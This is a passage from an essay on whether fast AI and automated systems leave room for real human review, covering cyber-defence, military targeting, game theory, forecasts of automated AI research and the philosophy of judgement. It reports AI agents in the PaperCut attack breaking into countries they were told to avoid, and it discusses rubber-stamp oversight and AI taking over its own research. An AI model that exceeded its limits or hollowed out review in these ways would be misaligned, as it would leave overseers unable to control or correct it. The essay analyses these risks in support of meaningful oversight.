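Suppose a school's security software can either disconnect a suspicious computer at once or wait 20 minutes for a technician to respond. The software raises 1,000 alarms a year, of which 20 are real attacks. A needless disconnection wastes an hour of someone's work, so acting at once wastes 980 hours a year. If waiting lets half the real attacks spread, and each takes 500 hours to clean up, waiting wastes 5,000 hours a year. The software should therefore act at once, even though 98% of its alarms are false.

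The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act quickly here, though it is usually a reason to wait. The school can reconnect a computer in a minute, but it cannot get back stolen records. A hospital would have to make exceptions for computers that keep patients alive. An attacker who knew the rule might also set off false alarms to make the school disconnect its own computers, so someone has to decide beforehand how much the software may shut down on its own.

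### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

Once a software flaw becomes public, attackers try to exploit it before its users have installed a fix, called a patch. The Zero Day Clock, a project started by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, measures the time from the publication of a flaw's official record to the first confirmed attack. These figures come from Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*:

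| Year of the flaw | Flaws counted | Median days to attack | Mean days to attack | Attacked by the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026, to May | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

Part of this fall comes from the way the project counts. If attackers first exploited a 2018 flaw in 2024, it enters the 2018 average as a delay of about six years. A flaw published in January 2026 can enter as four months at most, because the project compiled the table in May. The averages for recent years leave out flaws that attackers will first exploit later, so they look shorter than they will eventually be. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* acknowledges this bias and says that the data cover only the roughly 1.5% of published flaws that attackers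 are confirmed to have used.

Jericho (2026), who works on a rival database, VulnDB, raises further problems in *Zero Day Clock*: almost nobody kept catalogues of exploited flaws in 2018, and a flaw's official record may appear long after people first learn of it. A late record can make an ordinary attack look like a zero-day, an attack that comes before the flaw is public. For 2024, the Clock counted 320 zero-days and VulnDB 89. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports a figure from VulnCheck, one of the Clock's data suppliers, of almost 30% for 2025, up from 24%. This is far below the Clock's 54%, though the two may not count the same flaws.

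Zero Day Clock's headline average also varies considerably. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) gave the average in April as under 20 hours, while Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) gave just over a day. The project changed its method during the year. In February, it still counted the publication of demonstration code as an exploit, whether or not anyone had used the code in an attack. Its forecast of one minute by 2028 extends a curve fitted to these data and deserves little weight.

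*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a count by the security company Rapid7 that doesn't depend on any comparison with 2018. Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026, on average three days after disclosure. By contrast, defenders take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). So the Clock probably exaggerates how much attackers have sped up, but defenders are still far too slow.

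Human deliberation may not be the reason patching is slow. If a patch takes 87 days and a manager's approval accounts for two of them, letting a machine approve it still leaves 85 days.

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two critical flaws. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the maintainers, who had one full-time employee between them, didn't at first think the problem urgent and then debated how to fix it without breaking other software. They released a patch on 21 October 2026. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that updates surged for two days and then dropped sharply, with 32.5 million services still vulnerable after nearly a week. Faster approval would not have helped the owners who had to wait for their hosting company, or those running versions so old that no official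 patch existed.

Attackers tried to exploit the flaws almost immediately but had little success. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts, and a researcher had confirmed 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had made easy to break into. Nobody had reported mass exploitation. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) then reported the first confirmed break-ins at real organisations, some of them affiliated with the US government. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still found only a handful of confirmed break-ins among millions of attempts. To succeed, an attacker has to know how the target's memory is laid out, which is hard to discover remotely without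 crashing the program.

Other flaws are easier to exploit. WordPress, which runs many websites, published a security update in July 2026. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* recorded the first probe the next morning and mass exploitation within 48 hours. Defenders can't always tell in advance how easy a flaw will be to exploit.

Reacting quickly to the PHP flaws also caused disruption. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice on the flaws. These choices were reasonable given what people knew then, and easy to reverse. But a machine that took a site offline after every alarming report would often cut users off from services they needed when no attack was coming.

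Attackers still leave some decisions to people. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an espionage group that used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. People chose the targets and goals and stepped in at certain points, while the agents chose the commands. Rapid7 found the same division of work in the cases it tracked. Only 8% of the threat reports it reviewed mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. Defenders can also divide decisions between people and agents in this way.

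### Whether adding a person helps

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that people can make a fast military system worse, because even a good decision-maker decides badly when choices arrive too fast. US policy assumes instead that people and machines have different strengths and will do better together than either would alone. The paper's title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When they can't keep up, they eat the chocolates or stuff them into their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

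Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope in similar ways. An officer with 20 strikes to consider might approve them as one package, or accept whatever the AI recommends. He might also change the settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach him. The machine would then in effect make the decisions, though the records would still show a human in the loop. If he instead considered each strike properly, the later recommendations would be out of date by the time he reached them.

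This is a plausible account of how people behave under pressure, but Hill and Gerras don't compare the results of any system with and without human approval. They also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI that wasn't. That may be true, but the comparison leaves out a person advised by the first AI, who might do better than either.

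The Cipher Brief describes a dilemma for human reviewers. A reviewer who repeats the AI's work leaves little point in using AI, but there is little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. The article allows that reviewers still catch obvious mistakes of a kind that AI is bad at noticing. But a reviewer who can't follow the work may approve it without understanding it, however much time he has. The article cites a 2025 ProPublica investigation as an example that doesn't involve AI. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain US government cloud systems and hired American "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes, which the escorts often didn't understand.

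The article proposes slowing the system down, or narrowing what it does, until a person can check it properly. Where this is impossible, it argues that the military should admit the decision is automatic and place more of the responsibility on the people who built the system and set its limits. Admitting this is better than pretending that a person decides, but it doesn't make the automatic decision acceptable. An automatic decision might be acceptable for a missile interceptor, but many people would say it never could be for a strike on a family's home.

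### Finding targets and approving them

The best-known account of how long people spend reviewing AI-proposed targets concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. In 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that officers faced extreme pressure to strike quickly and relied on lists they could not properly check. One officer, whom Hill and Gerras quote, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said there were always 36,000 more targets waiting. Both spoke anonymously. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts examine each target independently.

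If the officers' account is right, Lavender was a conveyor belt of the kind Hill and Gerras describe, but its speed in finding names didn't force anyone to approve them quickly. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 36,000 targets in 200 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,000 hours, or nine 40-hour weeks for 50 officers. An army that wanted proper reviews could have assigned those officers or struck fewer targets.

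Commanders can answer that some strikes can't be delayed. A rocket crew may be visible for two minutes before it fires on a town, and people would die if review took half an hour. But that argument doesn't apply to a man asleep at home whose name has been on a list for a month. The time for review should depend on what the target is about to do, not on how fast a computer found it. More time helps only if the reviewer can see the evidence and is free to say no.

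### The review game

An army might accept all this and still fear that an enemy who skips review will win. We can test this argument from competition with a simple game in which two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to have people review important decisions. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 |
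| **A skips review** | 3.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

A does better by skipping review whatever B does, getting 3.5 instead of 3 if B reviews and 2 instead of 0.5 if B skips. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both reviewed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither is reckless or thinks review worthless.

The table leaves out accidents. Suppose that a rival who skips review can expect to lose *c* on average because of mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. With *c* = 1, A gets 2.5 by skipping while B reviews, which is less than the 3 A would get by reviewing too. If B skips, however, A gets 1 by skipping and 0.5 by reviewing. Each now wants to do whatever the other does. If *q* is the probability that A gives to B reviewing, A should review when

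$$3q + 0.5(1-q) > (3.5-c)q + (2-c)(1-q)$$

which simplifies to *q* > 1.5 − *c*. With *c* = 1, A should review if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. With *c* = 2, A should review whatever B does, since skipping brings 1.5 against a rival who reviews and nothing against one who skips.

Only losses to the player who skips count towards *c*. If an army bombs the wrong house, most of the harm falls on the people inside, so the army may act as though *c* were close to zero, even when the harm is severe. Military targeting therefore tends to resemble the prisoner's dilemma, unless courts, allies or voters punish the army for its mistakes. Customers can also suffer much of the harm from flaws in software. The Zero Day Clock's supporters want to make software makers liable for damaging flaws, which would raise *c* without requiring anyone to trust a competitor.

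Software makers face a situation much like the game in which each side copies the other when they handle security flaws. They often keep a flaw secret until an agreed date so that everyone can prepare a patch. A company that releases its patch early protects its own customers but alerts attackers to the flaw while other companies' customers are still exposed. Each company does best to wait as long as it trusts the others to wait. In one case involving PHP, the details leaked two days early and one company released its patch ahead of time, so the PHP maintainers had to rush out theirs.

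AI makes that trust harder to maintain. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a secret flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. If a rough idea is enough to find a flaw, even a small leak can make waiting dangerous for everyone.

Some accidents are damaging enough to make review worthwhile whatever competitors do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had good reason to fear another such failure even if every competitor kept updating all customers at once, and it began releasing updates of that kind in stages.

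Rivals who meet repeatedly also have more reason to review. Suppose A and B play the original game, without accident costs, every month, and each reviews until it catches the other skipping. A company that skips gains an extra 0.5 a month until its rival notices. After that both skip, and it gets 2 a month instead of the 3 it got when both reviewed. If the rival takes six months to notice, the company gains 3, then loses it all over the next three months. Skipping benefits only a company that cares little about what happens after nine months, perhaps because it is about to run out of money. The same may be true of a country that expects to win a war within weeks.

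This depends on the rival noticing. B can see how often A releases software, but it can't easily see whether A's engineer spent an hour reading the code or clicked "approve" after 20 seconds. Token review therefore makes cooperation harder, and it also fails to catch mistakes.

Two armies that both fear an accidental war can gain by slowing down together. The people who broke into PaperCut systems had no interest in such an arrangement, so defenders could gain nothing by trusting them. Defenders need speed against these attackers because waiting does harm, which is the argument from delay.

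### When both sides are fast

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can stop them. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive share prices down within minutes.

Suppose two navies have patrol drones that answer any hostile act automatically. To be safe, each navy limits its drones to a reply 80% as strong as the act that provoked it. If the drones judge each other correctly, after 20 replies the exchange has shrunk to about 1% of its original strength. But if each side's sensors overestimate hostile acts by half, every reply is really 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as strong as the act before it. In general, if the rule sets replies at a fraction *r* of what the drones perceive and they overestimate by a factor *m*, the strength after *n*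 replies is

$$I_n = I_0 (r m)^n$$

so the exchange dies out only if *rm* is below 1. In this case it is 38 times as strong after 20 replies. At two seconds per reply, that takes 40 seconds, and an officer who needs five minutes to find out what is happening arrives long after the shooting has started.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on commanders to set the rules in advance. Both navies might have spent years on their rules, and each set might look cautious by itself. But neither navy could have tested its rules against the other's, because rivals keep their rules secret.

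No war is known to have begun this way, so the argument that a flash war could happen rests mainly on reasoning and on the analogy with markets. The PaperCut attack offers some evidence that fast agents can stray from their orders. The attacker, whom investigators believe to be Russian-speaking, had a list of 28 countries to avoid, yet the agents broke into organisations in several of them, including Russia and China. If a government's agents made the same mistake, they could attack a nuclear power that it had told them to leave alone. That country's automatic systems might then strike back before either government knew about the first attack.

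Fear of such a disaster may not be enough to make either side slow down. Suppose that, in the game where skipping review lowers the skipper's payoff by 1, it also lowers the other side's payoff by 1, because both suffer in an accidental war. If both skip, each now gets 0 instead of 1. But when B skips, A loses that extra 1 whether or not A reviews, so the loss doesn't affect A's choice. A should still review only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

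A navy can reduce the danger without trusting anyone if it separates defence from retaliation. Its ships could shoot down incoming missiles automatically but wait for an officer's approval before firing at whoever launched them. Destroying a missile kills nobody and gives the other side's automated systems less to react to, while the officer gains minutes to find out whether the attack was a mistake. But the ship has to survive those minutes, and if it carries 20 interceptors and the enemy has 30 missiles, its captain will want to destroy the launchers before the interceptors run out.

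## The view that people and institutions will go on setting the pace

Drones can escalate a fight within seconds because no step of the exchange has to wait for a person, but most work does have to wait for people or physical processes. A company that uses AI to find a promising drug in an afternoon must still recruit volunteers, give them the drug and follow their health, often for years. A builder who gets an instant design from AI still needs a permit, and the concrete still has to set. Some writers conclude that the world as a whole won't move fast just because AI does.

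The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known form in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their argument doesn't require AI to stop improving. A new capability changes little until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use the product and organisations reorganise around it. Narayanan, in a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists what slows each stage:

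| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Capable models may be unreliable, and developers must learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

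Narayanan illustrates the last stage with the electrification of factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. He also recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wanted people to stop training as radiologists, because he expected deep learning to do the job better within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, though Narayanan knows of no particular skill at which radiologists outperform AI.

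In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that giving people access to a capability doesn't mean they will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so adoption no longer depended on users' habits, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

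### What remains after machines speed up

Amdahl's law, which limited how much faster the city could decide about its school, also explains why much faster machines can leave people in control of the pace. Take a company that needs 100 days to produce a new version of its accounting software. Programming and testing take 90 days, and people spend the other ten deciding what to build and whether to release it. If AI does the 90 days of work 1,000 times faster, the total is

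$$\frac{90}{1000} + 10 = 10.09\ \text{days}$$

The company is about ten times faster, not 1,000 times. People's share of the time has risen from 10% to 99%, and making the AI another 1,000 times faster would save only about two hours.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it also shows why a manager might want to remove the people. Cutting a day of human work used to shorten the process by 1% and now shortens it by 10%. Cutting all the human work would reduce the process to about two hours. If the company starts each version when it finishes the last, it now produces 36 a year instead of fewer than four, and the human work grows from about 37 days a year to 362. The pressure to remove people would exist even without rivals who skip review, though they add to it.

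People may not spend all of the ten days thinking, either. A proposal might sit in someone's inbox for nine of them, and removing that wait would not take away anything that defenders of human pace care about.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they want reforms that let institutions change faster. They agree that clinical trials may hold up new drugs even if AI finds the drugs quickly, but ask whether regulators could work differently or whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

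### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Open-source software, which anyone may use and unpaid volunteers often maintain, shows what happens when AI speeds up one step much more than the next. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models to search software for flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the project had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger, which lists only some of these flaws, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

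People need time to check whether a flaw is real and to repair it. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by Tuskira, a security company, of about nine weeks of the project. Anthropic reported about 25 verified flaws a day, and maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5. The maintainers usually acknowledged a report within five hours, so they weren't ignoring the problem. But at that rate of repair, they would have needed more than two and a half years to clear the existing backlog, even with no new reports. Companies that use the software then commonly spend two to six weeks testing a repair.

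These counts probably make the backlog look worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws in Garrity's analysis. Some reports don't need a repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability. The severity of a flaw is also hard to judge from the code alone, because it depends on how people use the program. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, and that only one of those ratings survived review.

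Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers by removing the review. In October 2026 it launched a free scanner that sends findings to maintainers who sign up, "without human review or triage", as Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that human testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though 11 duplicated known issues or other findings. Skipping review saves Anthropic time, but maintainers must now do the checking that its reviewers used to do.

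Organisations with more money and staff can speed up the work that people do. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed around 100 flaws a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. Human limits on speed can therefore ease greatly within a year. However, Microsoft's customers still have to install the fixes, which can take months.

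### The forecast that AI will take over AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects people to lose their role in setting the pace of AI research first. It is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately make development much slower. At roughly that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

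Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They then extended several trends, most of which point to 2027. One trend, based on staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, points to mid-2028.

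Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how far AI research is from full automation. If the steps of research happen one after another, a speed-up of 1.7 means that AI has removed at least 41% of the time they used to take. A tenfold speed-up would mean removing at least 90%, probably including much of the time researchers spend deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill Lifland and colleagues call research taste. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to this. They see a growing gap between tasks where a program can easily check success and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

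METR's estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the lower end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. The forecasters have also changed their dates repeatedly. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had put his prediction at around 2030 after progress proved slower than in the scenario. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, and in November the group returned to 2027 for AI research. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that has moved this much in a year could easily move again.

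The scenario has nevertheless held up fairly well where people can measure it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the pace they had expected. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still take decades to change hospitals, because an AI company can use a new tool on the day it works, without recruiting patients or waiting for a planning permit. The two sides disagree more about what happens next. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. One reason to agree is that a sufficiently capable system could learn how a firm works, so the firm's staff would have less to learn about the system.

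Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside it, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. Their reply is strongest for physical limits. Nobody can find out in a week whether patients survive for five years. But a legislature can change a law that requires a five-year trial, and a company that expects to profit from a faster process has a reason to lobby for the change.

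### Where few human steps are left

Work can speed up most where few people need to agree and a computer can check the result:

| Work | What still takes time |
|---|---|
| Writing a formal proof | Choosing what to prove |
| Breaking into computers | Choosing targets and finding a way in |
| AI research | Choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them |
| Updating a company's own software | Deciding what to build, reviewing it and releasing it safely |
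| Developing a drug | Recruiting patients, observing them and satisfying regulators |
| Building a power station | Getting permits, materials and workers |
| Changing a constitution | Debating, voting and persuading opponents |

Many of the limits that slow useful products don't protect people from attackers, because attackers don't need their victims' consent. The agents that exploited the PaperCut flaws did not have to wait for victims to learn a new tool, but defenders still had to test and install patches. The argument that society adapts slowly is therefore more reassuring about sudden unemployment than about cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this by calling for more resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm.

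Narayanan and Kapoor already expect AI to keep improving, so another benchmark record would do little to settle the dispute. Their view would gain support if AI companies automated most of their research but the time from discovering a drug to approving it barely changed. The AI Futures forecast in particular would lose support if reviewers kept rejecting AI's open-ended research. It would look much stronger if METR's estimate kept rising, or if a leading company found that its research went just as fast without human researchers. If processes outside AI companies then became several times faster within a few years, Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view would be hard to defend.

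A shrinking backlog of software flaws would be harder to interpret. Maintainers might be using AI to understand and approve ten times as many repairs, which is the kind of adaptation Kapoor and colleagues hope for. Or they might be letting AI write and release repairs that nobody reads, in which case people would no longer be setting the pace.

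## Is reflective judgement different in kind from optimisation?

If reflective judgement is only slow computation, machines should eventually be able to do it faster than people, and perhaps better. Keeping serious decisions at human pace would then be a precaution needed only until machines were good enough. If judgement is something other than computation, making machines faster will not bring them closer to it.

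Some people think judging is a search for the option one's reasons best support. They accept that humans do this slowly and can't put all their reasons into words, but think a machine with enough data and computing power could do all of it. Their opponents think at least one part of judging is not a search for the best-scoring option, and that no amount of data or power would enable a machine to do that part. Leo XIV's denial that moral judgement is calculation is a religious version of this view. Secular versions differ on which part machines lack.

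### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later argued for limits on what people should ask computers to do. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, a computation that people can program, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and can take in emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

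Weizenbaum's main objection was that computers ought not to make certain judgements, even if they can. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes a passage in which he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right. He objects because they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

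Suppose a hospital program uses the records of earlier patients to predict whether psychiatric patients will harm themselves if they go home. Weizenbaum compares such programs to a sophisticated way of flipping coins, which is unfair if the program is right more often than the psychiatrist. He made a better objection in 1972, when he warned that no human would be responsible for the machine's output, so nobody would have a basis for challenging it. A hospital can partly fix this by making a named doctor responsible for every discharge and requiring the program to list the facts that affected its prediction.

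Weizenbaum also quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt's complaint that certain government policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". Those policymakers were human, so putting a person in charge of a decision doesn't guarantee that the person will judge rather than calculate.

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the theme of his 2019 book, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith makes a stronger claim about what machines lack. He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and has to suit the situation. Smith expected reckoning to change the world, but thought that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgement. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*,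 he thinks the barrier is the way algorithms engage with the world, not a lack of computing power.

Today's language models can thoughtfully discuss whether the patient should go home. Smith could reply that this is still reckoning, because the model has no commitment to the patient and cannot take responsibility for her. But if commitment is part of the definition of judgement, no answer could be good enough to prove him wrong. The hospital mainly wants to know whether the answers are good, and Smith's distinction helps with that only if a lack of commitment leads to worse answers.

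### Two careers and a higher salary

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) gives a more exact reason to think that judging is not always a search for the highest score. Suppose a student could become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law offers financial security and philosophy offers intellectual excitement, and after careful thought she finds neither career better for her. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice. But she may well still not find law better, even with the higher salary.

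An optimiser that gives every option a single score cannot represent this. Let *v* be the score, *P* philosophy, *L* law and *L*⁺ law with the higher salary. Since neither *L* nor *P* is better, they must have the same score, and the raise improves on *L*, so

$$v(L^+) > v(L) = v(P)$$

which makes law with the raise better than philosophy, as the student denies. No set of scores fits all her judgements, so there is no maximum to find. Chang concludes that two options can be comparable without one being better or the two being equal. She calls such options "on a par".

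| How A compares with B | Is there a difference in value? | Does it favour one option? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes | Yes, A | Choose A |
| Equally good | No | No | Flip a coin |
| On a par | Yes | No | Commit to one, or drift into it |

Chang uses a choice of desserts to answer the objection that one career may really be better and the student doesn't know enough to tell. Someone who has tasted lemon sorbet and apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to her right now. She may find neither better. If she adds whipped cream to the pie, she may like it more than before and still not prefer it to the sorbet. It is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

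The philosopher John Broome argues instead, in Andersson and Herlitz's collection on incommensurability, that such comparisons are vague. On this view, "the better career" has no sharp boundary, much as "bald" has none. Chang objects that if it were indeterminate which career was better, the student could reasonably settle the matter arbitrarily, and flipping a coin between careers seems wrong. Her objection depends on that intuition, and anyone who doesn't share it can accept leaving the choice to a coin or a machine.

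Even if Chang is right about parity, a program can handle it by scoring each option on more than one value. Suppose it rates law at 9 for security and 4 for excitement, and philosophy at 4 for security and 9 for excitement. The higher salary raises law's security to 9.5. The student thinks it reasonable to give security anything from 30% to 70% of the weight. At 30%, philosophy wins by 7.5 to 5.5, and at 70% law wins by the same margin. The raise improves law's score at every weight but doesn't change which career wins at either end of the range. The program can therefore report that neither career is better and that they aren't equal. Chang would probably consider this model crude, because she doubts that any common unit measures such values, but it does identify the choice as hard.

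In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang complains that current AI systems force a ranking of the options. She proposes teaching them to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can then commit to an option. For example, a student choosing between philosophy and law can commit to intellectual excitement, which gives her a reason to choose philosophy that she did not have before. Or she can drift into law because it will please her parents.

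Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that machines can never replicate this power to commit, though they may predict how a person would use it. A program could pick a career at random and stick to it, which would look much the same from outside. But the commitment would at best be the program's, and the student has to live with the career. That is a good reason to leave the choice to her, whatever machines turn out to be capable of.

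Making a commitment need not take long. Chang allows that someone can make one and abandon it a moment later. Most of the time spent deciding goes into finding out whether the choice is a hard one, and a machine could help with that.

### Questioning the goal

Another suggested difference is that reflection can revise the goal itself, as when the owner of Wiener's bottle factory asks whether he should be making bottles at all.

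A program could search over goals too. It might compare maximising bottles, profit or the welfare of the town, and rank each goal *G* by some further standard *M*:

$$G^* = \underset{G}{\arg\max}\; M(G)$$

It would give up bottles if *M* favoured profit, but nothing in the program would evaluate *M*. If a third standard were added to judge *M*, nothing would evaluate that standard.

People have a similar problem. When the owner gives up bottles for profit, or profit for his family, he relies on something else he values, and he can never set aside all his values at once. But his values have no fixed order. He might judge his work by what it does to his family life, and years later judge his family life by what he learned at work. This makes him different from the program with *M* at the top, but nobody has shown that every machine must have such a top standard.

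Language models do not obviously have an objective that they try to maximise. Developers use optimisation to train them, but it doesn't follow that a trained model pursues a high score when someone uses it. Similarly, evolution favoured brains that helped people's ancestors to reproduce, yet people use contraception. A language model told to maximise bottle production may well ask whether there is demand for the bottles.

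Developers also train models on explanations of values. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document mostly gives reasons for acting in certain ways instead of a list of rules. A model trained this way may learn the reasons and might then be able to apply them where no rule fits, or it may learn only to write like someone who weighs reasons. Good answers in familiar cases are not enough to tell which it has learned.

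### How people judge

Human reflection is a physical process. When the factory owner changes his mind, cells in his brain change their activity. If one physical system can judge, there is no general reason why another can't. That refutes the claim that no machine could ever judge, but it doesn't show that present machines do, because not every physical system can judge.

People also rationalise. A manager who dislikes an applicant's accent may sincerely explain that she turned him down for lack of experience. Critics of AI often demand that the reasons a machine gives for a decision match the ones that produced it. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026) argues that good judges often fail this test, even when they are honest and careful, because they may respond sensibly to uncertainty about what they ought to do without fully reflecting it in their written opinions.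 This doesn't show that the machine can be trusted, but it does mean that a possible mismatch between the machine's stated and real reasons is not, by itself, a reason to prefer a judge.

### When nobody knows what is better

The Hercules of Cox's title is an ideal judge imagined by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Some legal scholars argue that people have no right to a human decision, only to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox replies that this is little comfort when nobody is sure what "better" means. Even if a self-driving car could calculate exactly how badly it would injure everyone on the road, its owner could still be unsure whether it should turn and kill one person instead of five. Cox calls not knowing what one ought to do "normative uncertainty", and more facts may not remove it.

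Someone with normative uncertainty doesn't yet know what to ask for, which is easily confused with failing to give the right instructions. Cox retells a story from a children's programme in which children ask a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the bin. The children knew what they wanted but said it badly.

The usual engineering solution is to pick the most plausible theory and build it in. Cox shows why this can be irrational. Suppose a judge must decide whether to evict a tenant. She is 90% confident in a legal theory on which she should evict him, and on which letting him stay would be a minor mistake. She gives a 10% chance to a theory on which evicting him would be a terrible one. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a terrible one as 50, the expected losses are

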